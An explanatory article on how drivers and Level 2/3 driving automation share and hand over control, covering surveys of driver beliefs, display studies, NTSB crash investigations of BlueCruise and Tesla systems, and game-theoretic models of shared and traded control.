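A takeover request at least warns the driver that something is about to change. When the driver steps in without one, how much of the driving they take back depends on the system. A touch on the brake could turn off automated speed control alone or automated steering as well.

In their 2024 survey, Kim and colleagues asked 838 people, mostly in the United States and Britain, which tasks the driver and the automation would each be doing after each kind of input. They also collected the actual rules for Level 2 systems from the owner's manuals of nine carmakers.

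| Driver's input | Task | Expected to do it themselves, Level 2 | Expected to do it themselves, Level 3 | Level 2 rule in the nine makers' cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes | Speed | 87% | 83% | All nine switch speed control off |
| Turns the wheel | Steering | 94% | 85% | Five of nine switch steering off |
| Turns the wheel | Speed | 46% | 43% | None switches speed control off |
| Accelerates | Speed | 86% | 82% | About half switch speed control off, some only after a long press |

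Nearly half of the respondents thought that turning the steering wheel would give them control of the speed, but this wasn't true of any car in the comparison. Fewer than 3% of answers were "I don't know", so people who were wrong mostly had a definite belief. However, many had never used these systems (435 had tried adaptive cruise control and 284 lane-keeping), and a questionnaire can't show what they would do while driving.

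In the Level 3 answers, nearly all respondents seemed to understand takeover requests, but many did not seem to understand what happens when they override the automation. After a takeover request, more than 90% expected to handle speed, distance and steering themselves. After braking without a request, only 52% expected to have to steer, and 34% said they would not keep their hands on the wheel. A driver who brakes for a hazard might therefore not steer, even though braking has just switched off the automated steering.

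Experienced owners make similar mistakes. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan vehicles who used Level 2 automation at least sometimes. The owners watched a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other, and said how they expected their own car to respond.

Whether lane centring stays on when the driver steers depends on the maker. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes how four systems worked at the time. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist kept lane centring on while the driver steered. Tesla's Autopilot switched it off until the driver reactivated it. GM's Super Cruise also stopped lane centring, but resumed it automatically, sometimes with a delay, only after the driver had returned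 to the middle of the lane and stopped steering. In all four systems, braking switched off all the support, while pressing the accelerator overrode it only until the driver released the pedal.

In all four groups, most owners thought that lane centring stayed on. Those Ford and Nissan owners were right, but Tesla and GM owners answered in similar proportions, so many of them may have been right by luck. Beliefs about hands-free driving were little more accurate. About 45% of Tesla owners and 38% of Nissan owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although both systems required hands on the wheel. By contrast, 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners wrongly thought their systems were not designed for extended hands-free driving.

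The actual rules were still associated with a difference in what owners said they would do. Asked about overtaking a pickup and trailer that was driving close to the lane line, Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep both hands off the wheel. If the pickup had been weaving, they were 48% less likely. The absolute differences were small, because no more than 11% of any group chose that answer. Cautious drivers may also prefer some brands, which could account for some of the difference. Mueller suggests that drivers become less willing to steer if they have to reactivate the system every time. Having to reactivate it would raise c, the cost of stepping in, even for a driver who couldn't state the rule.

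### How false beliefs arise without anyone intending them

Each rule has a sensible purpose. If lane centring stays on when the driver steers, the driver can move away from a lorry without losing support, and has some reason to keep steering. If it switches off, the car can't start turning the wheel while the driver thinks they are steering alone. Mueller and colleagues note that supporters of switching it off say this avoids mode confusion. Yet most of the Tesla and GM owners, whose cars switch it off, believed it stayed on.

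A driver who learns on a Ford that the car keeps steering after they nudge the wheel and relax may expect the same from a borrowed Tesla with the older Autopilot. In the Tesla, the nudge turns automated steering off, but on a straight road the car keeps roughly to its lane for a moment, so nothing contradicts the driver's belief until the road bends. Drivers learn these rules mainly by trial and error, and most trials happen where a mistake has no consequences.

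A single car can also confuse drivers if it has more than one level of automation. Kim and colleagues cite research by Feldhütter and colleagues in which people who switched between Level 2 and Level 3 made more mode errors than people who used only Level 2. In the Gothenburg study, Kim and colleagues suggest that using Level 3 may also raise drivers' trust in the car as a whole, so that they relax at Level 2 even when they know which mode is on.

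This means that a car designed to predict its driver will often have a driver whose beliefs about the automation come from a different car, although none of this is belief-shaping automation.

### Would better displays solve the problem?

Novakazi and colleagues tested in Gothenburg whether a clearer display would help drivers understand what the car is doing, and found that it did not reduce errors. Every participant used both an older display with known ambiguities and a redesign with more explicit prompts. The researchers counted 31 errors with the older display and 33 with the redesign.

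The researchers attribute this to beliefs that drivers brought with them. They attributed 28 of the 64 errors to misunderstanding what each mode was for, 13 to experience with other cars, 12 to expectations often picked up from the media, and 11 to overconfidence about where the system could work. One participant wanted to use Level 3 in the city after reading that such systems worked well there, even though the researchers had explained that it was only for certain highways.

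This evidence against displays is weaker than it looks. The researchers used their judgement to assign each error a single cause, and five people made 37 of the 64 errors. The totals also combine the two displays, whose results differed. In Kim and colleagues' count, attempts to start Level 3 where it was unavailable fell from 16 with the older display to 3 with the new one, although the researchers doubt that the display was the reason. Hands-off driving at Level 2 rose from 4 cases to 7. The new display replaced the older one's large central picture of hands on a wheel with a small icon.

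*The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding of driving control* (Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), a much larger survey, found a similar split. It showed 45 display designs to 1,080 people with experience of Level 2. Changing the symbols for cruise control and lane-keeping did not significantly affect whether people understood who was controlling speed or steering. Instructions about hands were more effective. Without them, 82.5% of people knew that they had to hold the wheel. A picture of hands raised this to 87.8%, and adding the words "Keep hands on steering wheel" raised it to 94.4%, about two-thirds fewer errors than with no instruction.

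So displays seem to work well for telling drivers what to do, but much less well for explaining how the driver and the car share the driving. The IIHS survey of owners suggests one reason. To take part, owners had to find where their dashboard showed whether the car was helping to steer, so they could read the display, but they still had the rule wrong. A symbol that shows lane centring is on now doesn't show whether it will stay on after the driver turns the wheel, and the driver is probably looking at the road at that moment. Sound may not help either, since Kim and colleagues report that drivers in Wilson's study missed an unintended switch-off despite an audible signal.

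Drivers form some beliefs about the automation before they see any display. InsideEVs' report *IIHS* describes an older survey that gave people the names of Level 2 systems but not the makers. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 27% for "Super Cruise", although Super Cruise was the one that allowed hands-free driving.

In their 2024 survey, Kim and colleagues argue for consistent switching rules, including a return to fully manual driving after every takeover request, which most drivers already expect. Respondents were split almost evenly on what should happen to the speed when a driver turns the wheel, so that rule is harder to settle. Any common rule would surprise about half of them at first, but they would have to learn it only once.

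## What do crash investigations show about failed handoffs?

The drivers in Gothenburg and Düsseldorf made mode errors without coming to harm, mostly because nothing was in the way. Crash investigators see cases in which there was an obstacle. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable causes of serious crashes and recommends changes, though it cannot order them. Its reports often trace what the car and driver did second by second, but they contain much less about what the driver believed.

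### Two early Autopilot crashes

In 2016, a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, when his car drove into a lorry crossing the highway. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, which checked whether he was supervising by sensing the force of his hands on the steering wheel. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reviews this crash. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and sensed the driver's hands for 25 seconds in total, about 1% of that time. He may have held the wheel for longer, since a light touch produces little force, but the system kept driving with very little evidence that he was supervising. Because he did not respond to an obvious hazard that he had time to see, the NTSB inferred that he had stopped supervising.

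In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier. The driver, who died, had been playing a game on his phone. The NTSB calls this intentional misuse, which describes his behaviour but not his reasons. He might have believed that the car needed no help or would warn him in time, or he might have knowingly taken a risk.

### San Antonio and Philadelphia

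Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways while a camera on the steering column tracks where they look. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in this hands-free mode hit stationary cars at night, eight days apart. The crashes killed three people, all from the stationary cars.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact (speed limit) | 74.7 mph (70) | 72.4 mph (45) |
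| Stationary car in clear view | About 12 s | About 5 s, or less if traffic blocked the view |
| Last alert to look at the road | 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 s | 4 s on the central screen, 1 s on the road | On the windscreen throughout |
| Driver monitoring's verdict | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |
| Collision warning | No record | Requested in the last 0.2 s |
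| Braking or evasive steering, by car or driver | None | None |

In San Antonio, the driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda was stationary in the middle lane of a straight, lit motorway. He could have seen it from about 400 metres away, and another driver had just swerved around it. The 12 seconds he had match the time budget that covered 99% of drivers in the earlier illustrative example.

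The car sounded a chime and displayed a warning 29 seconds before the impact and again 8 seconds before, each time because the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. Eight seconds is longer than the time budget in most takeover experiments, but the alert only told him to look at the road, not that there was something ahead to avoid. He then looked up three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and went back to the screen after the first two.

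Those glances met the requirements of the driver monitoring system. BlueCruise gave an alert after a driver looked away for five seconds continuously, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver who looked up for 0.2 seconds after every 4.9 seconds away could therefore look elsewhere 96% of the time without an alert. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds. As with the film-watching driver at the start, a glance at the road was poor evidence that the driver understood what was happening.

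His attention was especially important because, above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design because sensors can mistake a distant sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention this limit. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was on in both cars, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to react to a stationary car at night and at high speed.

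This was a silent failure that followed from the system's design. In terms of the q × L rule, the chance of a collision if the driver did nothing was close to 1. The driver probably estimated it at close to zero, because most of what he had learned about the system would have come from following moving traffic.

The Philadelphia driver was travelling at 72 mph through a work zone where the limit was 45. A broken-down Toyota was in the left lane, and a Hyundai driver had stopped behind it to help. The monitoring camera recorded the Philadelphia driver's gaze as forward for the last five seconds, but its one photograph, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. The system classified his gaze as on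 the windscreen every time.

The car's sensors registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact, with the lowest confidence rating. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, and nobody knows whether it reached the driver. Even the quickest driver in BMW's Phoenix experiment took about twice that long to react.

This crash is weaker evidence about automation because the driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimates that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit, and she might have crashed even without BlueCruise. It also says that if she had been driving at 45 mph, she would have had nearly eight seconds to see the Hyundai, and her car's collision systems would have been more likely to help.

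Ford responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by the Oregon broadcaster KTVZ. That is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerns the system's design. For example, Ford let drivers use the hands-free mode in work zones and did not require the car's speed-limit system to be on at the same time.

### An override in Katy, Texas

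On 19 June 2026, a driver in Katy, near Houston, took control from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that also works on city streets. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car reached more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit, went straight on where the road ended at a junction, and crashed into a house, killing a person inside.

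The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". A driver might press the accelerator on purpose because he thought FSD drove too cautiously, or might press it after losing consciousness. The searches suggest an opinion about the system but don't show what he believed or intended that evening.

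The NTSB's preliminary report confirms the override but leaves the probable cause open. It does not say why the driver pressed the pedal, whether the car gave any warning, or whether FSD was still steering. Fortune (2026) nevertheless takes the finding to suggest that the software was not to blame, and The Next Web goes further, writing that the NTSB says the driver caused the crash.

The case also shows that the word "engaged" is ambiguous. TTNews (2026) reports that Tesla's head of AI said the system was not engaged at the time of the crash because the driver had overridden it. The same pedal data also fit the NTSB's description, which is that the driver had engaged FSD and then overridden it.

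### Two Teslas standing in live lanes

US carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Journalists at Electrek, an electric-car news site, have been matching these filings to police and press reports. Two of the matches concern cars that had stopped in traffic, as Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes:

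- **Seminole County, Florida, 6 October 2025.** A 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a motorway at about 9.25 pm. One lorry clipped it and pushed it into another.
- **Mesa, Arizona, 31 October 2025.** A 2020 Model 3 stopped on a motorway just after 3 am, and a large pickup hit it from behind.

*A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) describes the deaths of two Tesla drivers as near-identical. Tesla's filings list both cars' speed as zero and their driver assistance as verified engaged.

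Tesla redacted the crash narrative, the software version, and the field showing whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, claiming they were confidential business information. As a result, the public can't tell why the cars stopped, what they signalled to their drivers, or whether the drivers tried to move off. The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the car may have broken down. The driver may also have stopped responding, and the car could have been carrying out a fallback manoeuvre after a failed handoff.

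If it was a fallback, it created a new hazard. BlueCruise also slows to about 6 mph or stops completely when a driver ignores all of its alerts. A car that does this at night in a motorway lane becomes the kind of obstacle that neither Ford detected in time.

In Batavia, Illinois, in March 2026, a Tesla Model Y turned left across the path of an oncoming pickup, and a passenger in the Tesla died. Lambert reports in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (2026) that Tesla's filing lists driver assistance as engaged during the turn. Lambert infers that the system was Full Self-Driving (FSD), since basic Autopilot does not make such turns, but cautions that this does not mean FSD was at fault. Tesla has video and vehicle data that could show whether the software or the driver made the turn, but has not released them.

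Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) concerns a Model 3 in New Jersey, and Lambert's *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026) concerns a car that crossed to the oncoming side of a divided road. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) added more cases from the filings. The journalists matched partial records, so their reports establish much less than an NTSB investigation would. The reports show that driver assistance was in use around the time of each crash, but not who or what failed.

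### What investigators can tell about belief and intent

The NTSB attributes both BlueCruise crashes partly to overreliance on automation, which it defines as using a system without properly monitoring it or in situations it was not designed for. This finding concerns the drivers' reliance on the system and is little evidence of how much they trusted it, because the same data could have come from a driver who expected the car to brake, one who expected a warning, or one who gave it no thought.

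Investigators usually learn what drivers believed by asking them, but the NTSB could not interview either Ford driver. The San Antonio driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The Philadelphia driver said that her car was in "auto drive" and doing no more than 64 mph. She may have believed that the car was driving itself, or "auto drive" may just have been her name for BlueCruise.

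The NTSB also concludes that unfamiliarity with the systems played no part in either crash, but its own evidence makes this hard to accept. The San Antonio driver had covered more than 11,000 miles in his car and seemed knowledgeable when he spoke to Ford. However, an owner could know BlueCruise well and still be unaware of the 65 mph rule, since the manual leaves it out. The NTSB also acknowledges that investigators found nothing to establish how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with the system.

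The broader claim that automation encourages drivers to look away is better supported. The NTSB cites several on-road studies in which people looked away for longer, or used devices more, with Level 2 automation than when driving manually. This makes overreliance a plausible explanation for the San Antonio driver's behaviour, though he might have studied the map just as long without BlueCruise.

None of these cases shows automation deliberately influencing a takeover. BlueCruise issued its alerts on fixed timers, and the investigators describe no software that predicted the driver's response. Any influence the car had was a side effect. It held its lane and speed steadily, which gave the driver little reason to look up, and it gave no alert when he glanced up for a fraction of a second, which may have seemed like approval. For the redacted Tesla cases, the public record is too limited to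 confirm or exclude deliberate influence, though nothing in it suggests any.

### Defect investigations and recalls

NHTSA, unlike the NTSB, can investigate a suspected defect and require a recall. Its largest action on driver engagement led Tesla to recall about two million US cars in December 2023 for an Autopilot software update with stronger checks and alerts. NHTSA had found that the existing ones might not prevent misuse. In April 2024, the agency opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because crashes had continued in cars with the update.

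NHTSA was also conducting three investigations into BlueCruise when the NTSB made its recommendations in 2026, as Shepardson reported for Reuters. An open investigation does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect. It is also hard to say what counts as a defect in these cases, because a system can work as its maker intended and still leave drivers poorly prepared to take over.

### Does partial automation change the crash rate?

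The best available comparison found no safety benefit from partial automation. In a 2024 study for IIHS, which the NTSB summarises, Cicchino compared Nissans and BMWs that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After adjusting for factors such as headlight quality, Cicchino found that the Level 2 cars did not crash less often. Crash-avoidance features do reduce crashes, so comparing a new Level 2 car with an old car that has neither technology would wrongly attribute their benefit to the automation.

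The study can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. It compared cars by their equipment, and owners use Level 2 for only part of their driving. If they used it for a tenth of their miles and it halved the crash rate during those miles, the overall rate would fall by only 5% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95), which is easy to miss. If it instead raised the rate by half during those miles, the overall rate would rise by only 5%. The cars were also from model years 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise existed.

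The federal crash reports are more recent but less useful for comparing systems. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Some of the gap may reflect how the systems perform and how much people use them, but much of it probably reflects how carmakers find out about crashes. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data that the cars transmitted, whereas Ford's cars do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company.

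If two carmakers' systems were each involved in 100 crashes, but one company learned of 90 and the other learned of 10, the first system would look nine times as dangerous. Even a complete count would include crashes the automation did nothing to cause, such as when another driver hits a car that is using it.

Calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven with the automation on. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make carmakers report this mileage, but there is still no reliable industry-wide count. There is no count of successful takeovers either. A BlueCruise driver who looks up in time and steers around a stopped car does not appear in the federal crash reports. A hundred failed takeovers would be alarming if drivers had needed to take over a thousand times, but not if they had needed to ten million times.

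## How does game theory divide control between driver and automation?

BlueCruise's alerts came on fixed timers, whatever the driver was likely to do next. Some control engineers instead model the driver and the automation as players in a game, where each player's best action depends on what the other does. They use game theory, the mathematics of such games, to calculate how hard the automation should steer, or when control should change hands, given how the driver will probably respond. Most of this work consists of equations and computer simulations, and only a few experiments have compared the results with how real drivers behave.

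Some of these models deal with shared control and have to determine how much force each party applies. Others deal with traded control, in which only one party drives at a time, and have to determine when to switch. The simulator study *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) used both types of control, with four trials of each.

### Two torques on one wheel

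Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi (2025), in *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover*, use a standard model of a car moving at constant speed. It tracks six quantities: the car's sideways slip, its heading, how fast the heading is changing, its position across the lane, the angle of the steering wheel, and how fast the wheel is turning. If x stands for all six, then

rate of change of x = A × x + B × driver's torque + B × automation's torque.

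Torque is turning force. A describes how the car moves when nobody pushes the wheel, and B describes what a push does. B is the same for the driver and the automation, so the car responds only to their combined torque. If they push equally hard in opposite directions, the pushes cancel out.

Each player also has a cost to keep low. In simplified form it is

cost = Q × (tracking error)² + R × (own torque)², added up over time.

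The tracking error is the difference between the car's actual motion and the motion needed to follow its path. A player with a high Q relative to R corrects small errors firmly, while a player with a low Q tolerates them to save effort.

Neither player can minimise this cost alone, because the error depends on both torques. The solution therefore depends on how each player takes the other into account. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020) reviews the three usual assumptions. In a Nash equilibrium, the players act simultaneously, and neither can do better by changing only its own steering. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses its steering by taking the follower's response into account. In a cooperative solution, the players agree on a common goal and choose both torques together.

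A one-step example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the car is 3 units off its path. Each player corrects part of this error, and its penalty is the square of the remaining error plus the square of its own correction. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Solution | Driver's correction | Automation's correction | Error left | Driver's cost | Automation's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
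| Nash | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stackelberg, automation leading | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.88 | 1.80 |
| Cooperative | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The driver and the automation each do best by correcting half of the error the other leaves. If the total error is 3, each corrects 1 in the Nash equilibrium, because the other's correction leaves 2. In the cooperative solution, each also takes into account how its correction benefits the other, so both correct more and both end up better off.

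When the automation leads, it corrects only 0.6 because it predicts that the driver will make up part of the shortfall. This strategic automation lowers its own cost but raises the driver's, and the car ends up further from its path. The prediction harms the driver because the automation's cost leaves out the driver's effort. If the automation minimised the sum of both costs, the same prediction would lead it to correct about 1.3, more than in the Nash equilibrium.

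### How the costs become steering rules

On a real road, each push also changes the errors that both players will face later, so engineers solve the game backwards from the end of a short planning period. They assume that a player's total future cost is ½ × P × error², where P changes over time. That player's best torque is then

torque = −(B / R) × P × error.

This is a feedback rule: the further the car is from its path, the harder the player pushes it back. To find P when there is only one kind of error, engineers solve

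−(rate of change of P_D) = 2 × A × P_D + Q_D − (B² / R_D) × P_D² − 2 × (B² / R_A) × P_A × P_D,

where D stands for the driver and A, as a subscript, for the automation. The automation has the same equation with the subscripts swapped. These are coupled Riccati equations. The last term does the coupling, since it puts the automation's P into the driver's equation. If the automation is going to correct errors firmly, fewer will remain to cost the driver anything, so P_D is smaller and the driver steers more gently.

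A computer solves both equations together, working backward from the known cost at the end of the period. Shehmar and colleagues plan 1.5 seconds ahead in steps of 0.01 seconds. With six quantities in x, P becomes a six-by-six table of numbers, but the procedure is the same.

The calculation produces one steering rule for the driver and another for the automation, but the software can carry out only the automation's. The driver's rule is a prediction of how the driver will steer, and the automation's rule is right only if that prediction is correct.

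### Which solution do drivers follow?

*Game-theoretic modeling of the steering interaction between a human driver* (2015), by Xiaoxiang Na and David Cole, sets out four candidate models for a driver whose car also steers to avoid collisions. Three are the Nash, Stackelberg and cooperative solutions, and the fourth is a decentralised model based on ordinary optimal control. The models involve Riccati equations, which might describe how drivers steer even though drivers do not solve them.

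Na and Cole later tested the Nash game on people. *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior* (Na and Cole, 2021) first showed by simulation that Nash and Stackelberg drivers would steer differently. Na and Cole then measured how six drivers in a fixed simulator responded when the automation intervened in the steering. The Nash model followed the trend of the drivers' steering, and did so better than the classic driver model. *Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model* (Na and Cole, 2022) compared the errors of a Nash model and a conventional one for each of six drivers. The Nash model fitted three drivers significantly better, and the two models fitted the other three equally well.

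This is modest evidence that some drivers take account of the automation's actions. Na and Cole fitted only the Nash model to the measured steering, so their results don't show that these drivers follow a Nash equilibrium rather than a Stackelberg one. The drivers were also already steering when the automation intervened, which is a different task from taking back control after watching a film.

Designers have already used the Stackelberg assumption without that comparison. *Human-Machine Shared Control Approach for the Takeover of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers cars that exchange data and follow each other as little as half a second apart. A driver who resumes control at that distance may feel unsafe and brake hard, which endangers the cars behind. In the model, the driver wants a bigger gap, while the automation's goal is to match the speed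 of the car in front.

The automation leads in this game. Its software plans using a formula for how the driver will brake or accelerate in response to the gap, the difference in speed and the automation's own command. It chooses commands that should produce the response the plan requires from the driver. The car then carries out a weighted mix of the driver's and the automation's commands.

In computer simulations, disturbances died out along the line of cars only when the driver's share of control was below 32.7%. When the front vehicle braked hard, the cars kept a safe gap if drivers had less than 40% of the control, but collided if drivers had most of it. Wang, Li and colleagues therefore advise keeping the driver's share below 30% until the gap is large enough. No human drivers took part, and the reported gain in "perceived safety" is a measurement of simulated acceleration.

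Those scenarios do not test what happens when the automation misses a hazard. Under the advice, a driver who brakes for one would get less than a third of the braking they asked for. That is hard to reconcile with the SAE standard, which requires automation that a driver supervises to switch off immediately when the driver wants it to.

### Moving authority during the handoff

Many designs for gradual handoffs blend the two parties' inputs directly, with the driver's share rising from zero to one. Shehmar and colleagues leave the torques alone and change the costs that produce them:

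Q_D = α × driver's maximum Q
Q_A = (1 − α) × automation's maximum Q

At α = 0, tracking errors carry no penalty for the driver, and the automation does all the correcting. At α = 1, the roles are reversed. In the one-step example, the two Nash corrections add up to 1.5 for any α, and the driver's part is 1.5 × α, so raising α smoothly shifts the work from the automation to the driver.

The researchers compare six ways of moving α:

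| Transition | Driver's weight α during the handoff |
|---|---|
| Step | Jumps to 1 at the start |
| Linear | Rises from 0 to 1 at a constant rate |
| Sigmoid | Rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again |
| Exponential | Rises quickly, then levels off |
| Equal sharing | Stays at 0.5 |
| Adaptive | 0.5 if the car is exactly on its path, less if it strays |

The adaptive transition is the researchers' own proposal. Its formula is

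α = 1 − min(0.5 + k₁ × position error + k₂ × heading error, 1),

where k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the automation reacts. If the two error terms add up to 0.2, the driver's weight is 0.3 and the automation's is 0.7. If they reach 0.5, the automation does everything.

The printed formula has no term for time, although the researchers describe the scheme as depending on both time and performance. α cannot exceed 0.5 until the handoff ends, however well the driver performs, and then it jumps to 1. The adaptive transition therefore still includes the kind of sudden change it is meant to prevent, though the change is smaller and comes later than in the step transition.

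To represent different driving styles, the researchers had ten licensed drivers, aged 23 to 32, follow a set path in a driving simulator with a gaming wheel. They used these runs to estimate a separate Q for each driver. They then simulated the takeovers entirely by computer, using the feedback rule for each driver's Q in place of the person. In one scenario, a car travelling at 120 km/h had to move 3.75 metres sideways to avoid an obstacle seven seconds away. The handoff began three seconds into the run and ended at eight seconds. In a harder scenario, the car also had to return to its original lane.

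Each run received an error score that combined the car's distance from the path, its heading error, its sideways slip and the driver's steering angle. In both scenarios, the step transition had the highest total and the adaptive one the lowest, with the linear and sigmoid transitions in between. In the double lane change, equal sharing reduced the error by 10.64% compared with the step. The paper reports that the adaptive transition reduced it "further" by 14.44% but doesn't state the baseline, so the total reduction from the step is either about 14% or about 24%. The adaptive transition also left the simulated driver with less work. For one driver in the single lane change, the steering input ranged from −0.9 to 0.9, compared with −2.0 to 1.9 with the step.

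The scoring counts the driver's steering as an error, so a design scores better when the automation does more of the steering. The step transition leaves the driver to steer alone from the third second, while the adaptive transition gives the automation at least half the weight until the eighth. Much of the adaptive transition's advantage may therefore come from helping for longer, and equal sharing is a fairer comparison for it than the step transition.

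The simulated driver also starts correcting without any reaction delay and always has the car's exact position, whereas people in takeover experiments needed nearly three seconds on average to begin. More basically, the software sets α for both players in the simulation, but in a real car it could change only its own weight. Setting α to 0.3 will not make a startled driver care less about leaving the lane. If the driver pushes with full force from the start, the driver and the automation may steer against each other in a way the simulation never produces. Shehmar and colleagues leave tests with live drivers to future work. In a separate study, covered later under design, 32 drivers took over with shared control.

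Shehmar and colleagues call their game cooperative because both players want to follow the same path and know each other's costs. But they calculate a Nash equilibrium, in which each player minimises only its own cost. In the table for the one-step example, the first row shows the Nash solution and the last row shows the cooperative one, in which both players have lower costs and the car ends up closer to its path. Using the cooperative solution might therefore have improved the result, but it would require drivers to steer to reduce the automation's cost as well as their own.

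### When only one party drives

*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models traded control, in which either the human or the automation is driving at each moment. Each can act to change who is driving or do nothing. If both act, control changes hands. If the automation is driving and only the human acts, this is an override, which succeeds with probability p. It might fail because the controls respond slowly or because the software that arbitrates between driver and automation rejects the input. If only the automation acts, by requesting a takeover that the human ignores, the automation keeps driving.

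Both players minimise the same total cost, so they are a team and never have conflicting aims. Let v be the extra future cost of leaving the automation in control, compared with having the human drive. Let h be the human's cost of switching, such as the effort of turning attention back to the road, and a the automation's. With the automation driving, the sensible options cost

- stay: v
- override: (1 − p) × v + h
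- agreed handoff: h + a

The override cost includes v only when the attempt fails, which happens with probability 1 − p. A request that the human ignores costs v + a, so it is always worse than staying.

Comparing the options' expected losses in pairs gives the thresholds. Staying is better than an override when v < (1 − p) × v + h, which simplifies to v < h / p. An override is better than an agreed handoff when v < a / (1 − p). Staying is better than an agreed handoff when v < h + a.

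With h = 2, a = 1 and p = 0.8, overrides usually work, and the first two thresholds are 2.5 and 5. The team should stay when v is below 2.5, override when v is between 2.5 and 5, and use an agreed handoff when v is above 5. If p is only 0.5, an override is better than staying only when v is above 4 and better than an agreed handoff only when v is below 2, so it is never the best option. The team should then stay until v reaches 3 and use an agreed handoff above that. The table shows the costs at three values of v.

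| v | Stay | Agreed handoff | Override, p = 0.8 | Override, p = 0.5 | Best, p = 0.8 | Best, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 3 | Stay | Stay |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.7 | 3.75 | Override | Agreed handoff |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3.2 | 5 | Agreed handoff | Agreed handoff |

The ease of overriding thus affects when control moves as well as how. If v rises by 0.5 every second as a car nears roadworks, the team with the reliable override first acts after five seconds, and the other team acts after six. For simplicity, this comparison uses the same v for both teams, but in the full model v also depends on p, because the downside of leaving the automation in control includes the difficulty of taking control back later.

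The gap is much larger in a silent failure. The automation takes no part in an agreed handoff, so the human has only the override. The threshold is then h / p, which is 2.5 with the reliable override and 4 with the unreliable one. At the same rate of increase, the driver with the reliable override acts after five seconds and the other after eight. The longer wait is reasonable because the driver incurs h whether or not the attempt works, so an unreliable override is worth trying only when more is at stake.

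The earlier rule for taking over, q × L ≥ c, is a special case of this one, in which v is the expected loss q × L, h is c, and every attempted takeover works. If only a fraction p of attempts work, the rule becomes q × L ≥ c / p.

When the human is driving, control passes to the automation only if both agree and the cost of automated driving is at least h + a lower than that of human driving. In the example, v must fall to −3. Between −3 and the threshold for a takeover, whoever has control keeps it, so small changes in conditions don't switch control back and forth.

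### A gap in the printed rule

The theorem in *Flip-Team* gives the right answer at p = 0.8 but not at p = 0.5. At p = 0.5, its conditions use h / p = 4 and a / (1 − p) = 2 instead of the correct threshold, h + a = 3. If staying has to meet both conditions, the theorem leads to a handoff as soon as v passes 2, although staying is better until v reaches 3. If staying has to meet only the first, the theorem leads to staying until v reaches 4, although a handoff is better once v passes 3.

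The proof compares staying with an override, and an override with an agreed handoff, but does not directly compare staying with an agreed handoff. This omission matters when p is below h / (h + a), which is two-thirds here. The corrected rule is to stay only while v is below both h / p and h + a.

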